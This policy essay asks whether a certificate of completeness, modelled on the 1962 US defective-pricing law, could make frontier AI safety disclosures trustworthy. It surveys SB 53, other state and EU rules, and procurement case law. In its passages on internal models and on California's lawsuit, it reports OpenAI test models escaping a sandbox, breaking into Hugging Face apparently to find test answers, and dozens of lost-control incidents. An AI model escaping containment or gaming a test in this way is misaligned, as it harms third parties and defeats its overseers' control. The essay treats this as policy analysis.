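# Could Certifying Completeness Make AI Safety Disclosures Trustworthy? Lessons from US Defective-Pricing Law

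## The disclosure problem and the 1962 pricing law

The Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA), a 1962 US law, governs how the federal government negotiates prices with contractors when there is little or no competition. The contractor must disclose the cost facts behind its offer and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If it left something out and the omission raised the price, it must repay the difference. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make claims that outsiders can't easily check, about how dangerous a new model might be and how well its safeguards hold. The question is whether a similar certificate could make those claims more trustworthy.

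In both settings, one party holds the facts and another has to decide based on what it is shown. The first party can mislead by lying, but a document can also mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. A pricing example comes from *Role of the General Accounting Office in the Enactment and Implementation* (Keller, 1968), a speech by the general counsel of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal spending for Congress. A contractor has two quotes for a part and expects to accept the higher one. It can honestly base its estimate on that quote, but a buyer who sees only the higher quote can't know that a cheaper part exists. Once the contractor has the contract, it may switch to the cheaper supplier.

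The AI counterpart is a safety test that a company can run with the model's safeguards on or off. Most companies report only one of the two results, according to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a study from the research group FAR.AI. A reader who sees only the safeguarded result doesn't learn what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. The study's own tests found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was both highly capable of dangerous tasks and highly compliant with harmful requests, a combination that can be seen only by running both kinds of test.

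### System cards and evaluation reports

A system card is a document that a developer writes and publishes with a model, describing the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, includes results on whether the model refuses requests for hateful content or illicit advice. An evaluation report gives the method and results of one test or set of tests, and system cards summarise such reports. Some come from the developer's staff and others from outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

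*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, by Samadi, includes researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers, civil-society groups, internal safety committees and future auditors among a card's possible readers. Hardly any of them can check the card against the files it is based on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, starts from this imbalance and argues that developers should report safety-critical information to government and industry because developers have it.

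Outside evaluators close only part of the gap, because they too depend on what the developer supplies. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the model (including a version without its usual safeguards) and to its raw written reasoning, along with a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, so it depends on the developer for access but not for fees.

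Deeper access is new and still limited. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have tested models through a remote interface before release. They date the first assessment inside a developer's own systems to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's production systems. Even on site, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

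### How the certificate became law

Government price negotiators in the 1950s were in much the same position. In 1951, during the Korean War, Congress gave GAO the right to inspect the books of companies with negotiated contracts, and from 1957 GAO published a series of reports on overpriced defense contracts. Keller recalled that the contractor had typically overestimated costs that were already fairly firm, or had failed to properly consider its own recent costs.

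Keller cautioned that the audits did not show that most contractors had wilfully misled the government or that officials had been careless. The goods were complex and often unique, no competitor was bidding, and the government's negotiators were "not aware equally with the contractor" of the facts behind the price.

The certificate predates the law. The Air Force began requiring an early form of it in 1958, and in October 1959 the military's procurement regulations extended a certificate requirement to all the services for purchases above $100,000, unless competition, catalogue or market prices, or regulation set the price. At first the regulations did not provide for a price reduction if the data proved faulty, but they added one in January 1961. The Defense Department then argued that a statute was unnecessary.

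GAO undercut this argument when it checked whether officials were following the rule. The Air Force was complying, but in about half of the Army and Navy contracts that GAO examined, officials had not applied the requirement when they should have. *The "Truth-in-Negotiating" Clause of P.L. 87-653* (Lanoue, 1968) reports that Representative Carl Vinson, the bill's main champion, told the Senate that 121 contracts worth a total of $253 million lacked the certified data, out of 364 prime contracts signed since the regulations took effect. Vinson wanted the certificate required by statute so that officials would demand it. The bill became law on September 10, 1962.

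The weak point between 1959 and 1962 was that the buyer's officials were entitled to ask for a certificate but often didn't. A system card has no contracting officer, so anyone borrowing the idea would first have to give someone the job of asking for a certificate.

Critics objected early on that TINA punishes honest mistakes. In 1963 Representative Hébert, the House sponsor of the original bill, proposed limiting repayment to cases where the contractor knew its data were defective, but his bill never got a hearing. Keller answered that fraud statutes already dealt with dishonesty, so a pricing law that excused honest mistakes would add little. He also thought it unjust for a party to keep the gains from a bargain based on its own false statement, even an innocent one. If he was right, TINA is useful because it covers more than dishonesty.

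The law now appears in two titles of the U.S. Code. Sections 3701 to 3708 of title 10, a chapter headed *Truthful Cost or Pricing Data (Truth in Negotiations)*, cover defense purchases, and chapter 35 of title 41 contains a parallel text for civilian agencies. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets out the procedures for applying both.

### One contract in five steps

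A 1960 purchase of missile guidance sets illustrates the sequence. The purchase predates the Act, and the dispute over it arose under an earlier clause in the military regulations, but Lanoue describes the facts in unusual detail.

On March 22 an Air Force team asked the manufacturer, American Bosch Arma, for a quotation. The company answered on April 5, the Air Force amended its request five times, and on May 31 the company submitted a proposal for 49 units.

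Disclosure is the second step. Under TINA the contractor must supply its "cost or pricing data", meaning all the facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the negotiation significantly. Typical examples are labor costs and invoices from recent comparable sales. The data include the facts behind a judgment but not the judgment itself. The contractor must submit these facts or identify them specifically in writing. Keller insisted that a contractor should not be able to point auditors to "two carloads of records" and call that a submission. Air Force auditors could see American Bosch Arma's data on request all summer. In June they reviewed the May proposal and took no exception to its figures for purchased parts. Lower prices for some parts became available between June and August, but the company sent no update and the Air Force didn't ask for one.

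The third step is agreement on price. In August the Air Force decided on a new contract for 60 sets. The two sides negotiated in September, and the company still used its May figures. The contract was worth about $15 million.

At the fourth step, a contractor today would sign the certificate, a single paragraph in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certificate of current cost or pricing data*. The signatory declares that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, the data are "accurate, complete, and current as of" a stated date, normally the day of the price agreement. Under the same rule, a certificate is no substitute for officials' own analysis of the proposal.

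The last step, which many contracts never reach, is an audit and a new price. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Defective certified cost or pricing data* requires a contracting officer to request an audit after learning or suspecting, once the contract has been awarded, that the data were defective. If the defect significantly increased the price, the government can recover the increase, including the profit on it, plus interest on the overpayment. In the guidance-set case, the contracting officer put the unwarranted profit at $45,529, about 0.3 percent of the contract. The company appealed, and the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals ordered a price reduction.

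A sole supplier can't defend itself by arguing that the government would have had to pay its price anyway. A contractor also can't escape liability by not signing the certificate, because the duty to disclose the data applies whether or not it signs. The signature mostly serves to make someone check the data. The government may not reprice a contract merely because the contractor earned more than it forecast, since the law regulates what the contractor disclosed. An AI version built on the same lines would not treat harm from a model as proof that its system card was defective, or a signed certificate as a promise that the model is safe.

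### Which contracts are exempt, and why

The duty to provide certified data was meant to cover only some government buying. *Public Law 87-653* (1962) opens with a preference for formal advertising, meaning open competitive bidding, wherever feasible, and reserves certified data for what remains. Lanoue lists six original exemptions: advertised contracts, contracts under $100,000, prices that rest on adequate competition, catalogue or market prices of goods sold in quantity to the public, prices set by law or regulation, and exceptional waivers by the head of an agency. The modern list is similar. The current defense text, *10 U.S.C. § 3702*, covers prime contracts for which the government expects only one bid, above a threshold that rose to $10 million in mid-2026.

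Small contracts are exempt because the paperwork would cost too much. The main exemptions cover purchases where rivals bid or where the public buys the same product every day. In those cases, the government can already judge roughly what a fair price is from the market, so it has less need to see the seller's books. Keller described TINA as an answer for purchases where the "normal forces of the market" were not operating.

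But an exemption can expand beyond the cases that justify it. Congress has widened the commercial exemption to cover goods "of a type" that the public uses, a change that Toh and Gledhill (2025) criticise in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. One of their examples is the engine of the Chinook helicopter, whose cost Honeywell doubled after the engine gained commercial status. Another is Palantir's Maven system, AI software that helps commanders analyse satellite and drone imagery. The Army buys it as a commercial product, although there is little public market in which to compare its price. They have a point, because an exemption that rests on market information makes sense only where that information exists.

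The same reasoning suggests that a safety certificate would add most for what only the developer can see, such as unpublished test results, incidents during internal use and the behavior of a version without safeguards. Competition between developers doesn't reveal what one of them found in its own tests. A certificate would add fairly little for facts that outsiders can measure themselves. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Three involved no cooperation from the developer, and all three concerned Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download.

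### The proposal

Under the proposal, when a frontier developer releases a model, a responsible person would sign a completeness certificate stating that the company has disclosed all the safety-relevant facts it held on a named date. The company would be liable if it had not. The release corresponds to the price agreement under the 1962 law, and the system card and its supporting evaluation reports correspond to the cost data.

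No published proposal appears to model AI safety disclosure on TINA, so the analogy examined here has no established defenders. The closest proposals borrow from company accounting. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) calls for personal certification by AI executives, along with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body, modelled on the 2002 law that followed the Enron scandal. The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019) suggested using the same law's chief-executive certificate for aviation safety after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, also pointed to accounting and described financial audits as reviews of claims that management has already certified. These schemes focus on whether a company's statements and controls are sound, while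 TINA focuses on whether the company has left out any facts it possesses.

Current AI proposals do not quite require developers to certify that their disclosures are complete. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have developers certify that they complied with their own safety frameworks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would forbid a developer to knowingly convey a false impression in its report on a model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The bill would also have the outside verifier sign a promise that its own report omits nothing material, but the verifier knows less than the developer.

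The closest existing practice is probably an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, explained that METR redacted the checklist's specific language from the public version, and added that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Outside readers therefore can't tell exactly what OpenAI affirmed.

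*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues instead for a profession of private auditors, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". A certificate alone is open to the same complaint. Procurement combined certificates with audits, and GAO pressed for regular audits after contracts were signed because a certificate that nobody checks is of little use. Certificates also help auditors by establishing what the company claims to have disclosed.

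The harder objection is that TINA governs sales, which have a buyer and a price. When a contractor leaves out a cheaper quote, the government can estimate how much it overpaid and ask for the money back. A developer that leaves a worrying test result out of a system card hasn't overcharged anyone, and disclosing the result might not have changed any single reader's decision.

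## What AI developers must disclose today, and what they leave out

The first US law on what the largest AI developers must publish took effect in California on January 1, 2026. New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed their own laws, and the European Union has similar rules. These laws require developers to publish some documents and file others with officials. California and New York also prohibit developers from making misleading statements about the most serious risks. None of these rules requires developers to declare that they have left nothing out.

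### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report need only include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its safety framework.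 It can put all of this in a system card.

A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer that discovers its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would therefore not normally have to put that in the report.

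The summaries cover the assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, a policy on catastrophic risk that the law requires it to write and publish. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty of completeness. If the framework calls for a bioweapons test and the developer runs one, a report that omits the result doesn't comply, and the state can seek a penalty. But the developer chooses what the framework calls for. If a research team runs an unplanned test and gets a worrying result, the list of required contents doesn't clearly cover it.

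The same statute bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. TINA has no such exception. California's exception is narrower than the one Representative Hébert proposed for TINA in 1963, because honesty alone is not enough, but it still leaves the public to bear the consequences of a reasonable mistake.

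Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This would help in checking any future certificate, because an auditor could compare that version with the published text.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies the penalty only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that publishes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

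The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists how the bill's sponsors weakened it to answer opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also added the good-faith exception and moved risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Dropping the audits probably matters most here, because it left SB 53 with no routine check of a system card against the developer's files.

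### Internal models and incidents

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders. For models it uses only internally, a large developer sends summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets itself. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

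AI developers largely decide for themselves what to report about their internal use of models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies which facts they should include. The paper's proposed list includes how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. The paper accepts that some of this would help competitors or attackers, and suggests giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators or trusted outsiders the details.

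Under a separate rule, a developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tested the definition. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters off. The models found an unknown flaw in the only internal service with outside access, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

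According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute is slightly broader. Even if no one is injured, it also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer. One could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, but would still need to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

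The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, seems to accept that the law missed the case, since he reportedly called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Even if OpenAI had been required to report, it would have reported to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's law. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) summarise the duties in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. A developer must publish a safety framework and a transparency report, which can be a system card, as in California. It must also send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must report a critical safety incident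 within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and may not make materially false or misleading statements in its filings.

Connecticut's SB 5 contains a more unusual duty. According to Pao and colleagues, a large frontier developer must give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk. These summaries do not go directly to the public. But an executive who signed a statement about a model's safety would find it harder to claim later not to have known about a concern that had been in the quarterly summary.

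Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving its safety framework to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories also file a report on each model, which must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and oversee other models. They send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

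The Act goes further than SB 53 in one respect. The European Commission can fine a developer for giving an "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answer to a request for information, if the developer was at least negligent. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission's power to impose it dates from August 2026. An answer can therefore be unlawful because of what it omits, which is close to the idea behind TINA. But an official has to ask first, as in procurement before 1962, and the Commission's task is harder because it has to guess which tests a company might have run.

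### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could displace the state rules, and SB 53 expressly gives way to one that does. Attempts to pass such a law have stalled so far. The California Department of Justice recounts in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* that Congress rejected a first proposal to ban state AI regulation, and that 36 attorneys general opposed a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, in a letter. In October 2026 the federal approach was still largely voluntary. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that developers were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump.

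California is still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, describes its logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The guide urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The statute's text relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they claim.

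### Half-truths and silence

A ban on misleading statements covers some omissions but not others. The US Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), a securities fraud case. Macquarie owned a business that stored bulk liquids, including a high-sulphur fuel oil. A UN shipping agency had adopted a sulphur limit that would sharply reduce demand for that oil from 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were contracting for less storage, and its share price fell by about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that a securities regulation had required Macquarie to disclose such known trends, and that its silence was therefore fraudulent.

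The Court unanimously rejected that argument. The antifraud rule Moab relied on prohibits false statements and half-truths, which are true as far as they go but mislead by leaving out something critical. It does not prohibit pure omissions, where a company says nothing on a subject, even if another regulation required it to speak. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

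Congress can punish pure omissions. The Court's example was section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable if its registration statement for new shares omits a material fact that the law required it to include. Similarly, a contractor violates TINA if it fails to hand over the cheaper quote, even if nothing in its proposal is misleading.

*Macquarie* does not bind a court interpreting SB 53, but the two bans are worded similarly enough that a California judge might well reason the same way. Suppose a developer tests a model with its safeguards on and off, and publishes only the result with them on. If its system card concludes that the risk of catastrophic misuse is low, omitting the other result could make that conclusion a half-truth. But if the developer runs an unplanned test for some other danger, gets a bad result and never mentions the subject, there may be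 no statement that the omission makes misleading. A completeness certificate would cover both omitted results, so long as both were relevant to safety.

SB 53 narrows the gap. Large developers now have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so they can't stay silent on the subject, and the more they say, the more half-truths they can be held responsible for. A sweeping sentence such as "our testing found no serious concerns" might make it misleading to omit even the unplanned test, so a careful lawyer would take that sentence out.

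In the Cruise case, a court allowed investors to pursue claims over a half-truth. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and then dragged her roughly 20 feet. According to Pao and colleagues, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not disclose the dragging. Federal and state rules required Cruise to tell regulators what had happened, but the public learned the full story only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued in *Shamoon v. GM*. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and let key claims go ahead. The court found that the investors had adequately alleged falsity and guilty intent, but did not decide whether they had proved either.

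These investors benefited because Cruise had chosen to talk about the accident and regulators had a fuller account on file that could be compared with its statements. An AI developer whose incident falls outside the reporting rules doesn't file such an account, so a misleading public statement can stand for a long time because outsiders have nothing to check it against.

In the same ruling, the court held that investors could sue Cruise for calling its cars "Level 4" but not for calling them "fully driverless", because "Level 4" is defined in an engineering standard and so had a technical meaning against which the facts could be checked. Pao and colleagues, who are partners at a law firm, advise companies that in public statements "the safer course is to use plain, nontechnical language". That is sensible advice for a client but bad for readers of system cards. If a company's only duty is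 not to mislead, it lowers its legal risk by saying less and saying it more vaguely. A duty to disclose the underlying facts counters that incentive, because a vague paragraph doesn't satisfy it.

### How complete disclosures are

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54 percent, so scientific difficulty doesn't explain a good part of the shortfall.

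Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as large as pausing development. Some companies had also weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 addresses this last problem by requiring large developers that make a material change to their framework to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

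These scores show whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. SaferAI researchers helped develop the standard used to score the companies, and a less demanding standard would have produced higher scores. A low score is not evidence that a company hid a test result. But it matters for SB 53 because the contents of the transparency report depend on the framework. If a framework commits a company to little, the company has little to summarise, and any failure to comply is hard to show.

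The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on what they disclose about their models, using 100 indicators that range from training data and computing power to risks and use. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The organisers had changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so the fall may overstate the decline in disclosure. IBM's score suggests that a company can meet nearly all the criteria if it wants to, although IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and may have fewer secrets to protect.

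Neither study measured completeness in TINA's sense, which would be the share of relevant facts in a company's possession that it disclosed. An outside scorer can see that a system card has no section on bioweapons, but not whether the company ran the test and left it out or never ran it. Only the first case would be defective under a completeness certificate, because a certificate doesn't cover facts the company doesn't hold. The existing scores are therefore decent evidence that outsiders get little information, but weak evidence of how much companies withhold.

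### Late and missing disclosures

Two releases in 2025 show how omissions happen. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, its name for a short system card, and published one about three weeks later. It said it considered the first release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

In both cases, the company classified its own product, and that classification determined whether the public got a document. SB 53 now replaces OpenAI's judgment with a computing threshold, though usually only the developer knows how much computing power it used. Google's reason loosely resembles an exception in the statute, under which making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it doesn't count as deployment. A company might try to describe an experimental release in those terms.

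In the most serious dispute, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the state, OpenAI had recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

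OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The complaint about being singled out has some merit. When the attack became public in July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. Others may have had failures they didn't disclose, and when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose are the ones that attract subpoenas.

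The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair-competition law allows it to rely on breaches of other statutes. But the state does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the figure of more than 80 incidents became public through a lawsuit, not a transparency report. OpenAI plainly had that information. Whether it belonged in the system card of a model on sale depends on whether losing control of a different model in testing is a material fact about the one on sale, which is unclear under SB 53.

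## What must be disclosed: facts, judgments and unfinished results

A contractor preparing for a price negotiation must also decide which of its facts are material. TINA sets the test in its definition of cost or pricing data, which covers facts but not judgments. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines the data as all facts that, on the date of the price agreement, "a prudent buyer or seller would reasonably expect to affect price negotiations significantly".

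### The definition

"All facts" covers more than a company's accounts. An archived Defense Department pricing guide, *2.0 Chapter Introduction*, lists suppliers' quotes, changes in production methods, trends in labor efficiency and decisions to make or buy a part. A shipyard that has decided to buy a faster welding machine may therefore have to disclose that decision before its accounts show any savings.

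The "prudent buyer or seller" standard makes the test objective. A contractor can't withhold a figure because its own estimators thought it unimportant or didn't use it. Karen Manos, a procurement lawyer, notes in The Government Contractor's *Defining Cost Or Pricing Data* (2005) that the law requires a contractor to disclose its data but not to base its offer on them. If a company prices a valve from last year's invoice, it must still hand over this year's invoice showing a lower price.

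The word "significantly" excludes trivial facts. On a $50 million contract, a two-cent fall in the price of a few hundred screws would not affect the negotiation, while a 20 percent fall in the price of the engine would. The definition sets no dollar amount, so the cases in between are arguable.

Manos illustrates the exclusion of judgment with a task that has taken 100 labor hours on average. The contractor thinks various risks could push it to 120, so it bases its offer on 120. It must disclose the 100-hour average, which is a fact, but not its reasoning for the extra 20 hours, which are its opinion about the future. It must still disclose any facts it relied on in assessing the risk, such as a record showing that its main lathe broke down three times last year.

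Judgments are excluded because nobody can check them the way they can check an invoice. In a 1992 case about Litton Systems, which the law firm Covington quotes, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals described factual information as "discrete and quantifiable" and said people can verify and audit it. Litton's engineers had estimated how many hours each production task should take and added 13 percent for fatigue and delay. They had not measured any actual work, so the Board treated the estimates as pure judgment and Litton didn't have to disclose them.

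It is less clear whether the existence of a judgment counts as a fact. In December 2004 the Air Force circulated an alert accusing SAIC, a large contractor, of violating TINA. According to the alert, SAIC had analysed the risk of delays, broken equipment and internal inefficiency, and had added labor hours to its offers to cover that risk without disclosing the analysis. Manos argued that neither the analysis nor its existence was cost or pricing data. If an estimate's existence counted as cost or pricing data, the exclusion for judgments would be meaningless, because every estimate exists.

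Federal regulators took a somewhat different view five years later. In the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Definition of Cost or Pricing Data* (2010), they wrote that "the existence of a judgment is factual", though its nature and amount are not. They also confirmed that officials may require a contractor to explain its judgments, including any allowance for risk, but not to certify them. Officials can therefore receive both certified facts and uncertified judgments in the same negotiation.

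### Reports that mix facts and estimates

Many company documents contain both facts and judgments. The best-known ruling on such documents is *Texas Instruments* (1987). The company had compiled an internal report on what a complete system would cost. For each part, it picked one past job that it considered a good guide to the future, then added up the costs of those jobs. The costs were facts, but choosing the jobs took judgment. The Board held that the report was cost or pricing data.

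The Texas Instruments case gives less support than it seems to for government lawyers' argument that contractors must disclose mixed reports, because the company had already handed the report over. Morrison Foerster's *Try, Try Again* (2020) explains that the government complained that the estimating method was inaccurate and incomplete. The Board rejected this and found the report accurate, complete and current "with respect to what it represents". A company that presents an estimate as an estimate has not given defective data, even if a different method would have produced a better number.

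The Board came closer to compelling disclosure in a 1986 case about Grumman, an aircraft maker. Grumman had written a narrative analysis of a subcontractor's cost proposal, and the Board held that it was disclosable because it "adds meaning to the raw figures". The Board then narrowed this rule in 1995, when it rejected an $85.5 million Air Force claim against Lockheed. Under the *Lockheed* ruling, a contractor can keep a mixed document private if it has already disclosed the facts in it, according to Goddard (1995), in *When Does a Management Decision Have to be Disclosed Under TINA?*

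The Board also decided in *Lockheed* when a plan becomes a fact. Lockheed's personnel department had written a memo that set a goal of lower starting pay for new workers, and the Air Force said the company should have disclosed it. The Board described the memo as "ideas, not facts or even estimates". A plan becomes cost or pricing data only when someone with the authority to act on it decides to carry it out, and only if it bears substantially on costs. In 1986, Congress had required disclosure only once the company carried out the plan. It reversed itself in 1987 because a contractor could have avoided disclosure by waiting until the negotiation was over to carry out its plan.

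### Alloy Surfaces

In *Alloy Surfaces Company, Inc.* (2020), Judge Woodrow had to decide whether an unfinished cost report counts as fact. Alloy Surfaces makes decoy flares that helicopters fire to draw off heat-seeking missiles. In April 2006 the Army asked it to price a new order that would require raising output from about 37,000 flares a month to 80,000. Alloy planned to start production at two more plants and hire 234 people.

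Alloy submitted its proposal on April 18. On May 16 the Army placed a smaller, separate order for 33,379 flares, Delivery Order 13. Alloy made these in its original plant with new automated equipment, which saved labor and material. The two sides negotiated the April proposal from August 16 to September 25. Alloy completed Delivery Order 13 in early September, while those negotiations were still under way, but never gave the Army the figures from it. The data it supplied came from two older jobs without the automation, although it would use the same type of automated equipment for the order under negotiation.

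The two sides agreed on a price that assumed about 0.97 hours of labor per flare. The Army later calculated from the automated order that the figure should have been about 0.61.

The case depended partly on the events of one week. The data cut-off for the September cost report on the automated order was Sunday, September 24. On Monday the two sides agreed on a price. On Tuesday Alloy's chief financial officer, Larry D'Andrea, certified that the company's data were accurate, complete and current as of Monday. On Wednesday the Army awarded the order, for 700,000 flares at a total of about $57 million. On Friday, September 29, Alloy finished reconciling the cost report against its stock count and timesheets, and the report became available to management.

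In July 2014 the Army demanded $15,920,212 plus interest. It argued that Alloy should have disclosed its cost sheets for the automated order, including the ones from June and August. The Board ruled for Alloy in April 2020, more than thirteen years after the price agreement.

One ground was that the sheets were not cost or pricing data. They gave labor and material per flare, and to calculate those figures for a job still in progress, Alloy had to estimate how many finished flares its partly finished ones amounted to. Accountants call these "equivalent units". Suppose 600 hours of labor have gone into 1,000 unfinished flares. If a manager judges them half done, they count as 500 units, at 1.2 hours each. If the manager judges them 60 percent done, they count as 600 units, at 1 hour each, which lowers the labor cost per flare by a sixth without any change in the hours worked.

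Alloy also had to divide labor hours and a shared slurry of metals among several jobs, because its workers didn't record their time by job. Its figures for different jobs on the same production line in the same month varied by 33 to 500 percent. The Board concluded that the sheets were management tools that lacked "the requisite degree of certainty" for certification. It distinguished *Texas Instruments* because the report there contained checkable facts alongside estimates, while Alloy had used an estimate to calculate the key figures.

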